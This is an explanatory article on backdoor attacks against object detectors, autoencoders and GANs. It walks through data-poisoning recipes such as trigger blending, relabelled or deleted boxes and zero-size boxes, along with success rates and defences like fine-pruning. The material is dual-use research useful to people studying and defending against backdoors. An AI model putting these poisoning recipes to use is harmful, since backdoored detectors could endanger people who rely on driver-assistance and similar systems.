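# Backdoor attacks on object detectors, autoencoders and GANs, and how they differ from attacks on classifiers

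## Backdoors in classifiers, and what detectors and generative models output instead

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input carries a *trigger*, such as a small pattern, an object or a particular input value. On every other input the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label for it. An object detector, such as one that a driver-assistance system uses to find pedestrians and traffic signs, instead returns a set of rectangles, each with a class and a score. Autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs) return whole images. An attacker who targets these systems can aim at more than a changed label, and testing whether the backdoor works requires other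 measurements.

### The classifier backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier by altering nothing but training data. The attacker takes a small number of images, blends the trigger into each, changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice (the *target* class) and mixes them in with the clean ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, described a blending step that amounts to

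x' = αt + (1 − α)x

where x is the clean image, t is a trigger image of the same size, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how visible the trigger is. At α = 0.2 every pixel of the poisoned image takes a fifth of its value from the trigger. If α varies across the image, with 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else, the same formula pastes an opaque patch. The owner of the dataset then trains the model as usual. Since the trigger is the one thing all the poisoned images have in common, and it predicts their label perfectly, a network that relies on it lowers its training error.

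*Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. Chen and colleagues tried the method on a face-recognition network, using a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. They added 115 images to the training data, each blended with a pattern of random noise at α = 0.2. When they blended the same pattern into test images at α = 0.5, the network identified 97.43% of them as the target person. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poisoned data. When they blended the pattern into test images at α = 0.1, the ASR was only 1.83%, so an ASR means little without the trigger strength used in testing.

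Backdoor attacks can also work on classifiers that are not deep networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports success rates between 0.9667 and 1.0 for classifiers that include random forests and linear support vector machines, tested on two standard sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, for a support vector machine at a *poisoning rate* (the share of training images the attacker altered) of 20%.

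*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, divides attacks into two groups by how much the attacker controls. A *data-poisoning attacker* can alter part of the training data but not the training procedure. The attacker in the face-recognition experiment is a weak example, with no knowledge of the network or of the clean training images. A *training-control attacker* trains or retrains the model, and so can also change its loss function (the quantity that training minimises), its settings or, in some cases, its architecture.

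*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the second situation in detail. A user who lacks computing power sends a description of a network to an outside trainer, gets the trained weights back, and accepts them if accuracy on a held-out set of images reaches an agreed level. A backdoored model can pass this check because it measures only accuracy on clean images. The user chooses the architecture, so the trainer has to put the backdoor in the weights. Backdoors can also spread through model repositories, from which people download a trained network and adapt it to their own task. Gu and colleagues put a backdoor into a classifier of US traffic signs and then retrained it on Swedish signs, and the trigger still lowered accuracy by 25% on average.

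The two kinds of attacker can use the same method. Gu and colleagues allow the trainer to do anything, including setting weights by hand, but in their experiments they mainly poison the training set. Wu and colleagues therefore classify BadNets as a data poisoning attack.

### What a detector returns

An object detector outputs a list whose length depends on the image. Each entry holds a class, the coordinates of a *bounding box* (the rectangle around the object, usually given by two opposite corners) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector's training annotations have the same form but without the scores. An attacker has more to edit in these annotations than in a classifier's label, and can change a box's class, move the box, delete it, or add one where there is no object.

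Judging such a list requires a rule for when a predicted box is in the right place. The usual measure is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area where two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a real object's box runs from (0, 0) to (100, 100), in pixels, and the predicted box runs from (20, 10) to (120, 110), they overlap in a rectangle 80 pixels wide and 90 high, or 7,200 square pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,200 = 12,800 square pixels, so the IoU is 7,200 / 12,800, or about 0.56. The prediction counts as correct at the common threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.75.

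Most detectors first produce several boxes for each object, then remove the extras with *non-maximum suppression* (NMS). NMS keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until it has kept or deleted every box. Implementations commonly run NMS separately for each class, so if a network puts a "stop sign" box and a "speed limit" box on the same sign, NMS keeps both.

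The standard accuracy score starts from *average precision* (AP), which is computed for one class at a time. Evaluators sort all the boxes of that class in the test set by confidence and check them from highest to lowest. A box is correct if it overlaps a real object of the class by at least the IoU threshold and no earlier box was matched to that object. Otherwise it is a false positive. After each box, they compute precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If the test set contains two dogs and the detector returns three "dog" boxes with confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, of which only the second is false, precision is 1 when the first dog is found and 2/3 when the second is found. The AP is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3, or about 0.83. Without the false box, it would be 1.

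*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on backdoors in detectors, computes it at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The main score for COCO, a widely used detection dataset, averages it over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers for the same detector.

### One photograph through two detectors

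Suppose a street photograph, 1,000 pixels by 600, shows a pedestrian and a stop sign. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) processes it in two stages that share their first layers. Those layers turn the photograph into a grid of features, about 60 by 40. At each grid position, the first stage, called the *region proposal network*, places nine reference boxes, or anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000. For each anchor it outputs a score for "object or no object" and four numbers that shift and stretch the anchor to fit the object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) at an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.7 reduces these to about 2,000 proposals, and when the detector is in use, up to 300 of the best go on to the second stage. The second stage takes the features inside each proposal, assigns a class or "background", and refines the box again. A final round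 of NMS ideally leaves one box on the pedestrian and one on the sign.

During training, anchors for the proposal network are labeled by their IoU with the annotated boxes. An anchor is positive if its IoU with some annotated box exceeds 0.7, or if no other anchor has a higher IoU with that box. It is negative if its IoU with every annotated box is below 0.3. Anchors in between, such as the one with the IoU of 0.56 computed above, normally contribute nothing to the loss. The loss is the sum of a classification error over positive and negative anchors and a box-fitting error over positive anchors only.

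A data-poisoning attacker can exploit this rule by putting a trigger on the pedestrian and deleting the pedestrian's box. The anchors there no longer match any annotation, so they become negative examples, and the first stage learns to score a triggered pedestrian as background. If the attacker keeps the sign's box and only changes its class to "speed limit", the first stage's training doesn't change, because that stage only separates objects from background. The false label enters training at the second stage. The two edits can therefore leave backdoors in different parts of the network. In *Towards Robust Object Detection*, Zhang (2024) built a defence that uses disagreement between these parts, for instance when the first stage locates a proposal correctly and the second misclassifies it.

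*YOLO* locates and classifies objects in one pass. The original version, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a 7 by 7 grid. The cell that contains an object's centre is used to detect that object. Each cell predicts two boxes, for a total of 98 per image, and one set of probabilities for the dataset's 20 classes. Each box also has a confidence, which should equal the IoU between the predicted box and the real one, or zero if the cell contains no object. Multiplying a box's confidence by its cell's class probabilities gives the box a score for each class. NMS matters less than in Faster R-CNN's predecessors because the grid spreads the boxes out, but it still adds 2 to 3 points of mAP.

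The YOLO loss is a sum of squared errors with separate terms for box position and size, for confidence, and for class. Deleting the pedestrian's box from the annotations sets the correct confidence for its cell to zero and removes the cell's position and class terms from the sum, unless another object has its centre there. Changing the stop sign's class affects only the class term. Adding a false box on empty road gives the network a position, a class and a high confidence to match there.

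The two designs also differ in how far a trigger can be from an object and still have an effect. The original YOLO uses features from the entire image to predict each box. In Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 base, each position of the proposal network depends on a window 228 pixels wide, so a patch in the top left corner of a photograph 1,000 pixels wide cannot influence a proposal at the right edge. Deeper base networks have wider windows.

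Some newer detectors do not use non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicate boxes. *YOLO26* (2026), an analysis of the YOLO release of that name, lists YOLO26 and YOLOv10 (2024) as NMS-free. YOLO26 assigns each object to a single prediction during training, so duplicates should not arise, but if a backdoor does produce one, no later step will remove it.

Everything above assumes an attacker who can change only the training data. An attacker who controls training can also change the loss to train for the desired behaviour directly. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), for example, adds a penalty on confident predictions of a triggered object's true class.

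### Networks that return an image

An *autoencoder* consists of two networks in a row. The encoder compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, the *latent vector*, and the decoder produces an image x̂ from that list. Training minimises the *reconstruction error*, the difference between x̂ and x. A common choice of error is the *mean squared error* (MSE), which is the squared difference at each pixel, averaged over all pixels. Because the latent vector is much shorter than the image, the network cannot copy its input and has to capture what the training images have in common.

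MSE is awkward for judging a backdoor because it can be low even when a small part of the image is blatantly wrong. Suppose an image is 256 by 256 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1, and the decoder's only error is a patch of 16 by 16 pixels that it makes white instead of black. The patch is 256 of the 65,536 pixels, so the MSE is 1/256, or about 0.004. A brightness error of 1/16 at every pixel, which a viewer might barely notice, gives the same MSE.

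A plain autoencoder also has no labels to falsify, which the classifier attack relies on. The correct output for each image is the image itself, so an attacker who can only add images containing the trigger to the training set teaches the network to reproduce those images. To make the network return something different, the attacker has to change the target output paired with each triggered input. Data poisoning can do this when the dataset consists of input-output pairs, as it does for networks that turn one image into another, such as a noisy photograph into a clean one. Otherwise, the attacker needs control over training.

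The *variational autoencoder* (VAE) modifies the autoencoder so that its decoder can generate new images. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent number instead of a fixed value, and during training the model draws the latent vector at random from the distribution they define, then decodes it. The loss is the reconstruction error plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the encoder's distributions depart from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). After training, the decoder can generate an image without the encoder, using a latent vector drawn from the standard normal distribution. The image should resemble the training images without copying any of them.

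A *GAN* reaches the same end without an encoder. A generator G turns a random latent vector z into an image, and a discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, give the standard objective, which training minimises over G and maximises over D:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is the average over many draws. The first term is high when the discriminator scores real images near 1, and the second is high when it scores generated images near 0. The generator influences only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that the discriminator scores near 1. Training alternates between the two networks. Ideally, the generated images end up following the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator does no better than chance. After training, users keep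 only the generator.

Nobody can score a generated face pixel by pixel, because no correct version of it exists. The usual measure, the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), compares sets of images instead. It passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception, a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, and collects the feature values from one of its late layers. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of those features and computes

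FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature this reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations: means of 5 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 4 + 1 = 5. Identical sets score 0, and lower is better.

Training a good generator takes so much computation that many users download one instead, which gives attackers a chance to supply a backdoored one. Rawat and colleagues cite up to 40 days of GPU time to train StyleGAN, a well-known generator of faces. They define a successful backdoor by two properties. *Fidelity* is how exactly the generator produces the attacker's target when the trigger is present, and *stealth* is how normal its other outputs remain. FID on ordinary latent vectors measures only stealth. If the trigger is a single vector that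 random sampling will practically never hit, a generator can produce the attacker's image from that vector and still have an excellent FID.

### What to aim at, where to put the trigger, what to count

In a backdoor attack on a classifier, the attacker's target is one label from a fixed list. Chan and colleagues distinguish four goals for attacks on detectors: adding a false object, relabelling the triggered object, relabelling every object, and making an object disappear. These goals may not be fully separate, since Dunnett and colleagues treat disappearance as a special case of relabelling, with "background" as the new class. When a model outputs images, the target can be a single image or a distribution of images, such as offensive images from a cartoon generator.

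Placing the trigger is also simpler with a classifier, because the whole image gets one label. A detector's image may contain a dozen objects, and the trigger has a position and size relative to each. It might be on the object it is meant to affect, next to it, or in a far corner. A GAN's generator takes a latent vector as input instead of an image, so the trigger has to be in that vector.

Successful attacks are also harder to count for detectors and generative models. A classifier gives one label per image, so the attack succeeds if that label is the target class. A detector with a backdoor may return both "speed limit" and "stop sign" for the same triggered sign. Dunnett and colleagues found that the usual ASR counts this as a success, although the true label is still in the output. For generated images, somebody has to decide how close to the attacker's picture is close enough, because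 neither MSE nor FID has a built-in cut-off.

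## Rewriting boxes and labels in the training data

The simplest way to put a backdoor in a detector is to treat each annotated object like a classifier's training image, pasting a trigger on it and changing its class but leaving its box alone. Gu and colleagues did this in the traffic-sign experiment of *BadNets*. They used a Faster R-CNN and 8,612 images of US traffic signs, with each sign annotated with a box and one of three classes (stop, speed limit or warning). The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They could work out the trigger's position and size from the annotated boxes, but the boxes didn't include the sign's angle to the camera.

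For every trigger they trained two networks. One learned from triggered stop signs labeled "speed limit". The other learned from triggered signs of all classes, each with a random wrong label, which suits an attacker who only wants the detector to fail.

The stop-sign attack worked on 90.3% of signs carrying the yellow square, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network. But accuracy on real speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, 76.3% and 84.7%, so a user who checked each class separately could have noticed that something was wrong with the bomb network.

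In the random-label attack, the network with the yellow-square backdoor classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of triggered signs and 90.0% of clean ones correctly, so hiding part of the sign explains only a small part of the failure. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

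Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the backdoored network that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons help to explain why the backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs, because Gu and colleagues retrained only the fully connected layers at the end and kept the convolutional layers, as users often do when adapting a network. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network adapted from a US one without the backdoor.

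The 25% average drop in accuracy reported in the paper's summary matches a strengthened version of the attack. Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the backdoor neurons by 20 before handing the network over. This lowered accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger to 45.1%, about 25 points below a network without the backdoor, and accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. Only an attacker who controls training can edit weights like this.

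All these figures are classification accuracies. They give no information on whether the trigger moved a box, removed it or produced a second one.

### One image, four edits

*BadDet* made the boxes part of the attack. Chan and colleagues assume an attacker who poisons a dataset and publishes it for others to train on. The attacker picks one target class, "person" in their main experiments, and blends a small chessboard pattern into the image at α = 0.5 as the trigger. Later researchers still use much of this set-up. In *ODPure*, for example, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested a new defence on three of the four BadDet attack types, using BadDet's definition of success and a chessboard trigger of 29 by 29 pixels.

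Suppose a training image is 500 pixels wide and 375 high and shows a person, a dog and a car. Each annotation gives the top left and bottom right corners of a box, in coordinates measured from the top left corner of the image.

*Object generation* adds an object that is not there. The attacker puts the trigger at a random position and appends one box of the target class to the list, centred on the trigger. If the trigger has width w and height h and its top left corner is at (a, b), a false box of width W and height H has the corners

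(a + w/2 − W/2, b + h/2 − H/2) and (a + w/2 + W/2, b + h/2 + H/2)

Chan and colleagues used a trigger of 9 by 9 pixels and centred on it a false box 30 pixels wide and 60 high. If the trigger's top-left corner is at (200, 150), its centre is at (204.5, 154.5), and the box has opposite corners at (189.5, 124.5) and (219.5, 184.5). The box has roughly the proportions of a standing person, although it contains mostly empty road.

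*Regional misclassification* changes the class of each object that carries a trigger. The attacker puts a trigger at the top left corner of every box not already labeled "person", the target class, then changes the label of those boxes to "person" without changing their coordinates.

*Global misclassification* uses a single trigger in the top left corner of the image to change the class of every object to "person".

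*Object disappearance* alters the boxes of the target class itself, in this case "person". The attacker puts a trigger at the top left corner of every person's box and deletes those boxes from the list, but leaves the boxes for the dog and the car.

| Attack | Trigger (size and top left corner) | Annotation list after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | person (300, 80)–(380, 320); dog (100, 220)–(190, 320); car (20, 60)–(180, 150) |
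| Object generation | 9×9 at (200, 150) | the original three, plus person (189.5, 124.5)–(219.5, 184.5) |
| Regional misclassification | 29×29 at (100, 220) and at (20, 60) | person (300, 80)–(380, 320); person (100, 220)–(190, 320); person (20, 60)–(180, 150) |
| Global misclassification | 49×49 at (0, 0) | person (300, 80)–(380, 320); person (100, 220)–(190, 320); person (20, 60)–(180, 150) |
| Object disappearance | 29×29 at (300, 80) | dog (100, 220)–(190, 320); car (20, 60)–(180, 150) |

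The two misclassification attacks produce identical lists of boxes and labels and differ only in the pixels. If every object has its own trigger, the evidence for each false label is inside its box. If the image has only one trigger, in the corner, the network has to learn to connect it with the labels of several objects elsewhere.

The edits also differ in how suspicious they look. Anyone who opens the image can see that a dog labeled "person" is wrong, but a person without a box looks like an ordinary oversight, since annotators often miss objects in crowded scenes.

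### Counting successes

Chan and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) separately for each goal. In every case, a predicted box counts only if its confidence and its intersection over union (IoU) with the relevant box both exceed 0.5.

For object generation, the ASR is the number of "person" boxes that appear on triggers, divided by the number of triggers. A box's position affects whether it counts. If the detector places the 30 by 60 box 10 pixels too far to the right, it overlaps the intended box by 20 × 60 = 1,200 square pixels. The two boxes together cover 2,400 square pixels, so the IoU is exactly 0.5 and the attempt narrowly fails.

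For both misclassification attacks, the ASR is the number of objects whose predicted class changes to "person", divided by the number of annotated objects of other classes. If the detector relabels the dog in the example but not the car, the ASR for that image is 50%. Objects the detector misses still count in the denominator.

For disappearance, the ASR is the share of people whose boxes vanish because of the trigger. A box counts as vanished if its confidence falls from above 0.5 to below 0.5, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 would be enough. The actual drops were much larger. The vanished boxes had an average confidence below 0.22, while the average for people without a trigger was above 0.75. More than 80% of the vanished boxes scored below 0.15.

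Besides the ASR, Chan and colleagues compute average precision (AP) on triggered images against both the attacker's annotations and the true ones. A high AP for "person" against the attacker's annotations means the attack works, as does a low AP against the true annotations. For disappearance attacks, only the true annotations are useful, because the attacker's annotations contain no people.

Mean average precision (mAP) falls only slightly when a disappearance attack makes a detector miss most of the people in the test set, because mAP averages over all classes. A tester who checked only mAP would see little sign of the attack. On triggered images from PASCAL VOC, a detection dataset with 20 classes, Faster R-CNN's AP for "person" was 27.1, down from 76.6 on clean images. Losing 49.5 points in one of 20 classes lowers the mean by about 2.5, and the reported mAP fell from 76.7 to 74.5. On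 COCO, which has 80 classes, the AP for "person" fell from 56.8 to 11.2, while mAP fell only from 36.9 to 36.1.

### Adding an object is easier than removing one

Chan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN (with a VGG-16 base) and YOLOv3 (a later version of the one-stage detector YOLO) on poisoned copies of VOC and COCO. The table gives the ASR for each combination. The VOC columns refer to the 2007 edition, except for disappearance, which uses the 2007 and 2012 editions combined.

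| Attack | Poisoning rate | Trigger size | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 10% | 9×9 | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Regional misclassification | 30% | 29×29 | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Global misclassification | 30% | 49×49 | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Object disappearance | 20% | 29×29 | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

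The attacks used different poisoning rates and trigger sizes, so small differences between the rows mean little. These settings don't explain object generation's lead, however, because it had the lowest poisoning rate and the smallest trigger. More than 95% of its false boxes had confidence scores above 0.98.

Generation is easy because the trigger itself serves as the object. It looks nearly the same in every poisoned image, and the false box always has the same size and the same position relative to the trigger. The network only has to learn that this pattern is another kind of "person", much as it learns that people can sit or stand, and the rest of the image hardly matters.

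A disappearance attack trains the network to detect objects and, at the same time, to miss those that carry the trigger. For example, every person in the training images has a box, except people in the poisoned images who have a chessboard at the corner. The network still has to learn the features that identify people, but it also has to learn to cancel them when the trigger is present. Chan and colleagues describe this as offsetting the object's features, which they consider harder to learn than the trigger's own appearance.

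They also tested whether the trigger works merely by hiding part of the person. When they put the same triggers on people in test images and ran detectors trained on clean data, fewer than 5% of the people disappeared. Covering part of the person therefore accounts for only a small fraction of the 55% to 80% in the table.

Regional misclassification also has to overcome the object's own features, which still match its true class. It does well on VOC, but its attack success rate is 16 to 25 points lower on COCO. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop to COCO's many small objects, which the backdoored detector fails to find even with the trigger on them, and each missed object counts as a failed attack.

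Global misclassification also has to work on objects far from the trigger. In Faster R-CNN, an object's features depend on a limited window of the image, so the features of an object far from the top left corner may contain no trace of the trigger. YOLOv3 has a deeper base network with wider windows, which may be why its ASR on VOC is 14 points higher than that of Faster R-CNN. On COCO, however, the two detectors are only about one point apart, so window width can't be the whole explanation.

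Chan and colleagues write that global misclassification always has a lower ASR than regional misclassification on the same model and dataset, but in their own figures both attacks reach 75.7% for YOLOv3 on VOC. The AP for "person", scored against the attacker's annotations, still differs in that case, at 70.5 for the regional attack and 53.0 for the global one.

The ASR does not seem to capture the full effect of an attack. In the global attack on Faster R-CNN and VOC, the detector labelled 61.5% of the objects of other classes as "person", yet the mAP against the true annotations fell only from 66.4 to 57.3. If the detector had replaced the true labels of all those objects, the mAP should have fallen further. A likely reason is that many relabelled objects also had a second box with the true class, as Dunnett and colleagues found. They did not modify generation attacks, because existing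 ones already work well.

Chan and colleagues reported that the backdoors also reduced accuracy on clean images, by less than 10% for all four attacks. The reduction seems to have been larger when an attack falsified more labels. For YOLOv3 on VOC, the clean mAP was 78.7 after the generation attack, 74.8 after regional misclassification and 73.2 after global misclassification.

All four attacks needed much more poisoned data than Chen and colleagues' face-recognition backdoor, whose poisoned images made up roughly 0.02% of the dataset. The comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ in almost every respect. But an attacker who has to alter a tenth to a third of a dataset needs to control most of its supply or publish the whole dataset, as Chan and colleagues assume.

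### What the attacker can vary

Chan and colleagues varied these settings one at a time, using Faster R-CNN and VOC. The poisoning rate strongly affected all four attacks. A larger trigger helped generation and disappearance, while regional misclassification still worked reasonably well with a trigger of only 5 by 5 pixels. Generation and the two misclassification attacks worked about as well at a blending strength of α = 0.1, where the trigger is almost invisible, as at 0.5. Triggers showing a Pokéball, the sun or a watermelon worked about as well as the chessboard.

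Moving the trigger also had little effect. With triggers at random places inside the box, the ASR was 88.3% for regional misclassification and 67.8% for disappearance, compared with 88.2% and 67.3% at the corner. For global misclassification, with the trigger anywhere in the image, it was 58.9% instead of 61.5%. The positions were random in both the training and test images, so the results show that a network can learn a trigger without a fixed place, but not that a backdoor trained with the trigger at the corner will respond to it elsewhere.

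When Chan and colleagues changed the target class from "person", the most common class, to the much rarer "sheep", the change affected only the disappearance attack, which fell from 67.3% to 37.2%. With "sheep" as the target, generation reached 98.7%, regional misclassification 85.2% and global misclassification 69.4%.

This is because an attacker can add a false sheep to any image, or relabel any object as a sheep, but can only remove a sheep from an image that contains one. The poisoning rate in the disappearance test was therefore 1% instead of 20%, so the result reflects both a change of class and a smaller number of poisoned images. Chan and colleagues conclude that disappearance needs many objects of the target class. The trigger hid only 4.7% of the sheep from the clean model, so even this weak version was a real backdoor.

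### Does fine-tuning on clean data remove the backdoor?

Fine-tuning means training a downloaded detector further on one's own smaller dataset. *BadDet* states in its summary that fine-tuning on a clean dataset cannot remove the backdoor. Chan and colleagues tested this by training detectors on poisoned COCO data and then fine-tuning them on clean VOC data.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN, before | Faster R-CNN, after | YOLOv3, before | YOLOv3, after |
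|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | 95.4% | 93.8% | 95.8% | 92.1% |
| Regional misclassification | 62.8% | 18.1% | 59.4% | 17.6% |
| Global misclassification | 47.4% | 13.9% | 48.5% | 14.5% |
| Object disappearance | 80.0% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 50.9% |

The "before" figures come from COCO test images and the "after" figures from VOC, so the differences are approximate. The claim still clearly holds for the generation attack and mostly holds for the disappearance attack, but fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the two misclassification attacks. The wording in the paper's conclusion, that fine-tuning cannot *entirely* remove the backdoor, is more accurate.

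Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) offer an explanation for the survivors in *Fine-Pruning*. They rebuilt the random-label attack on traffic signs in a Faster R-CNN, adding a triggered copy of every training image, so that half of the training set was poisoned. They measured success as the relative loss of accuracy, 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs). Fine-tuning on clean images reduced it only from 99.1% to 92.1%.

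Liu and colleagues point out that gradient descent only changes the weights of neurons that at least one training input activates. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean images, so fine-tuning on those images doesn't change them. When they removed the neurons that were least active on clean images and then fine-tuned the network, a method they call fine-pruning, the attack's success rate fell to 28.8%. By their definition of success, this means the network classified about 62% of the triggered signs correctly.

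This explanation does not apply to every network. Fine-tuning alone reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero in a face-recognition classifier that Liu and colleagues also tested.

It does fit the generation attack well. Clean VOC images contain no chessboards, so nothing in the fine-tuning data trains the network to stop detecting a chessboard as a "person", which is still one of its classes. In the misclassification attacks, the backdoor also has to outweigh the features of a dog, a car or a television, and fine-tuning trains the network on those features again.

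Chan and colleagues give a related reason: the same class name can cover different objects in the two datasets. The VOC class for televisions, for example, includes computer monitors and laptops, while COCO has a separate class for laptops. After fine-tuning, the trigger turned only 5% of televisions into "person", but 38% of cars. The experiment changed the dataset and retrained the network at the same time, so it cannot separate the effect of clean training from that of new class definitions. A user who fine-tuned on clean images from the original dataset might remove less of the backdoor.

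### Boxes of zero size

In BadDet's disappearance attack, the trigger hides only objects of one chosen class. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2022), developed at the same time, describes a trigger meant to hide any object. Here too the attacker poisons the training data, adding a trigger to randomly selected objects of all classes and shrinking each object's box to zero size.

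Luo and colleagues write each annotation as the centre of the box, its width and height, and the class, and they make this change:

[x, y, w, h, c] → [x, y, 0, 0, c]

The trigger is a white patch in the middle of the object, a tenth as wide and a tenth as high as the object's box, so it covers 1% of the box. In the example image, the person's box is 80 pixels wide and 240 high, centred at (340, 200). The patch is 8 by 24 pixels, and the attacker changes the annotation from [340, 200, 80, 240, person] to [340, 200, 0, 0, person].

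A box with no area has an IoU of zero with every other box, so in Faster R-CNN most anchors on the triggered person become negative examples, as they would if the attacker had deleted the box. The two edits may still have different effects, because Faster R-CNN also counts the best-matching anchor for each annotated box as positive, and all anchors tie at zero for a box with no area. What the network learns from such a box depends on how the training software handles ties, or on whether it discards empty boxes beforehand.

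Luo and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy because missing boxes are common in real datasets. This argument applies better to deleted boxes than to empty ones, because a simple check for zero-width boxes would find the empty ones.

They tested the attack on COCO at a poisoning rate of 5%, using Faster R-CNN, Sparse R-CNN (which starts from a learned set of proposals) and TOOD (a one-stage detector). They report mAP instead of ASR, measured against the true annotations on a test set in which every object carries the trigger, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. This mAP is COCO's average over ten IoU thresholds, so it is not comparable with the BadDet figures.

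| Detector | Honest, clean images | Honest, triggered images | Backdoored, clean images | Backdoored, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4 | 35.2 | 36.9 | 10.6 |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 7.7 |
| TOOD | 41.7 | 39.2 | 41.1 | 13.5 |

On clean images, the backdoor lowered each detector's score by a point or less. The white patch alone lowered the scores of detectors without a backdoor by between 2.2 and 4.3 points, while the backdoored detectors lost most of their accuracy on triggered images. At the single threshold of 0.5, the backdoored detectors' AP on those images was more than 30 points below that of the detectors without a backdoor in every case.

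The attack worked less well on small objects. In all three detectors, small triggered objects kept about 40% of the AP they had in the honest detector, while medium-sized ones kept between 16% and 23%. A likely reason is the size of the patch, which is only 2 pixels wide on an object 20 pixels wide.

Three other trigger patterns gave similar results in Faster R-CNN, with an mAP between 8.8 and 10.4 on triggered images. Higher poisoning rates made the attack stronger but lowered the accuracy on clean images. Luo and colleagues also printed the patch, stuck it on objects such as a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and photographed them with an iPhone. In their example photographs, the backdoored Sparse R-CNN missed the objects with the patch and found the others, but they don't give a success rate.

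Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor. Luo and colleagues trained the backdoored Faster R-CNN further on 10% of the clean test images, and its mAP on triggered images stayed below 15. This agrees with BadDet's result for its disappearance attack, although here the clean images came from the same dataset as the poisoned ones.

Pruning the neurons that were least active on clean images did not help either. Removing more neurons lowered the mAP on triggered images further, whereas in the traffic-sign detector of Liu and colleagues, pruning alone had cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 35%. Part of the difference may come from measuring mAP instead of attack success. Pruning can damage a detector's ordinary ability to find objects, and mAP alone cannot distinguish that damage from the effect of the backdoor.

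A low mAP also doesn't show how many objects disappeared, because misplaced and duplicate boxes lower it too. Dunnett and colleagues later found both errors in detectors with this backdoor, and suspect that the zero-size boxes caused them.

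## Measuring success when one object can have several boxes

A few false boxes can sharply lower a detector's mean average precision (mAP) even when it still detects every object. Suppose a test set contains one dog. The detector puts a correct "dog" box on it with a confidence of 0.6, and three more "dog" boxes on empty grass with confidences above 0.7. Boxes are ranked by confidence, so the correct box comes fourth. Only one of the four boxes up to that point is right, which makes the average precision 0.25.

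Dunnett and colleagues measured the size of this problem when they re-tested earlier attacks for *BadDet+*. They ran Luo and colleagues' zero-size-box attack on COCO and measured both mAP on triggered images and the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of triggered objects that the detector no longer reported. They tested Faster R-CNN; FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts boxes from positions on the feature grid without anchors; and DINO, a transformer-based detector that matches a single prediction to each object during training. The table also gives the results of their own attack.

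| Detector | Zero-size boxes, mAP | Zero-size boxes, ASR | BadDet+, mAP | BadDet+, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 | 44.35% | 0.07 | 98.46% |
| FCOS | 4.89 | 28.65% | 0.26 | 96.95% |
| DINO | 0.19 | 97.88% | 0.86 | 97.59% |

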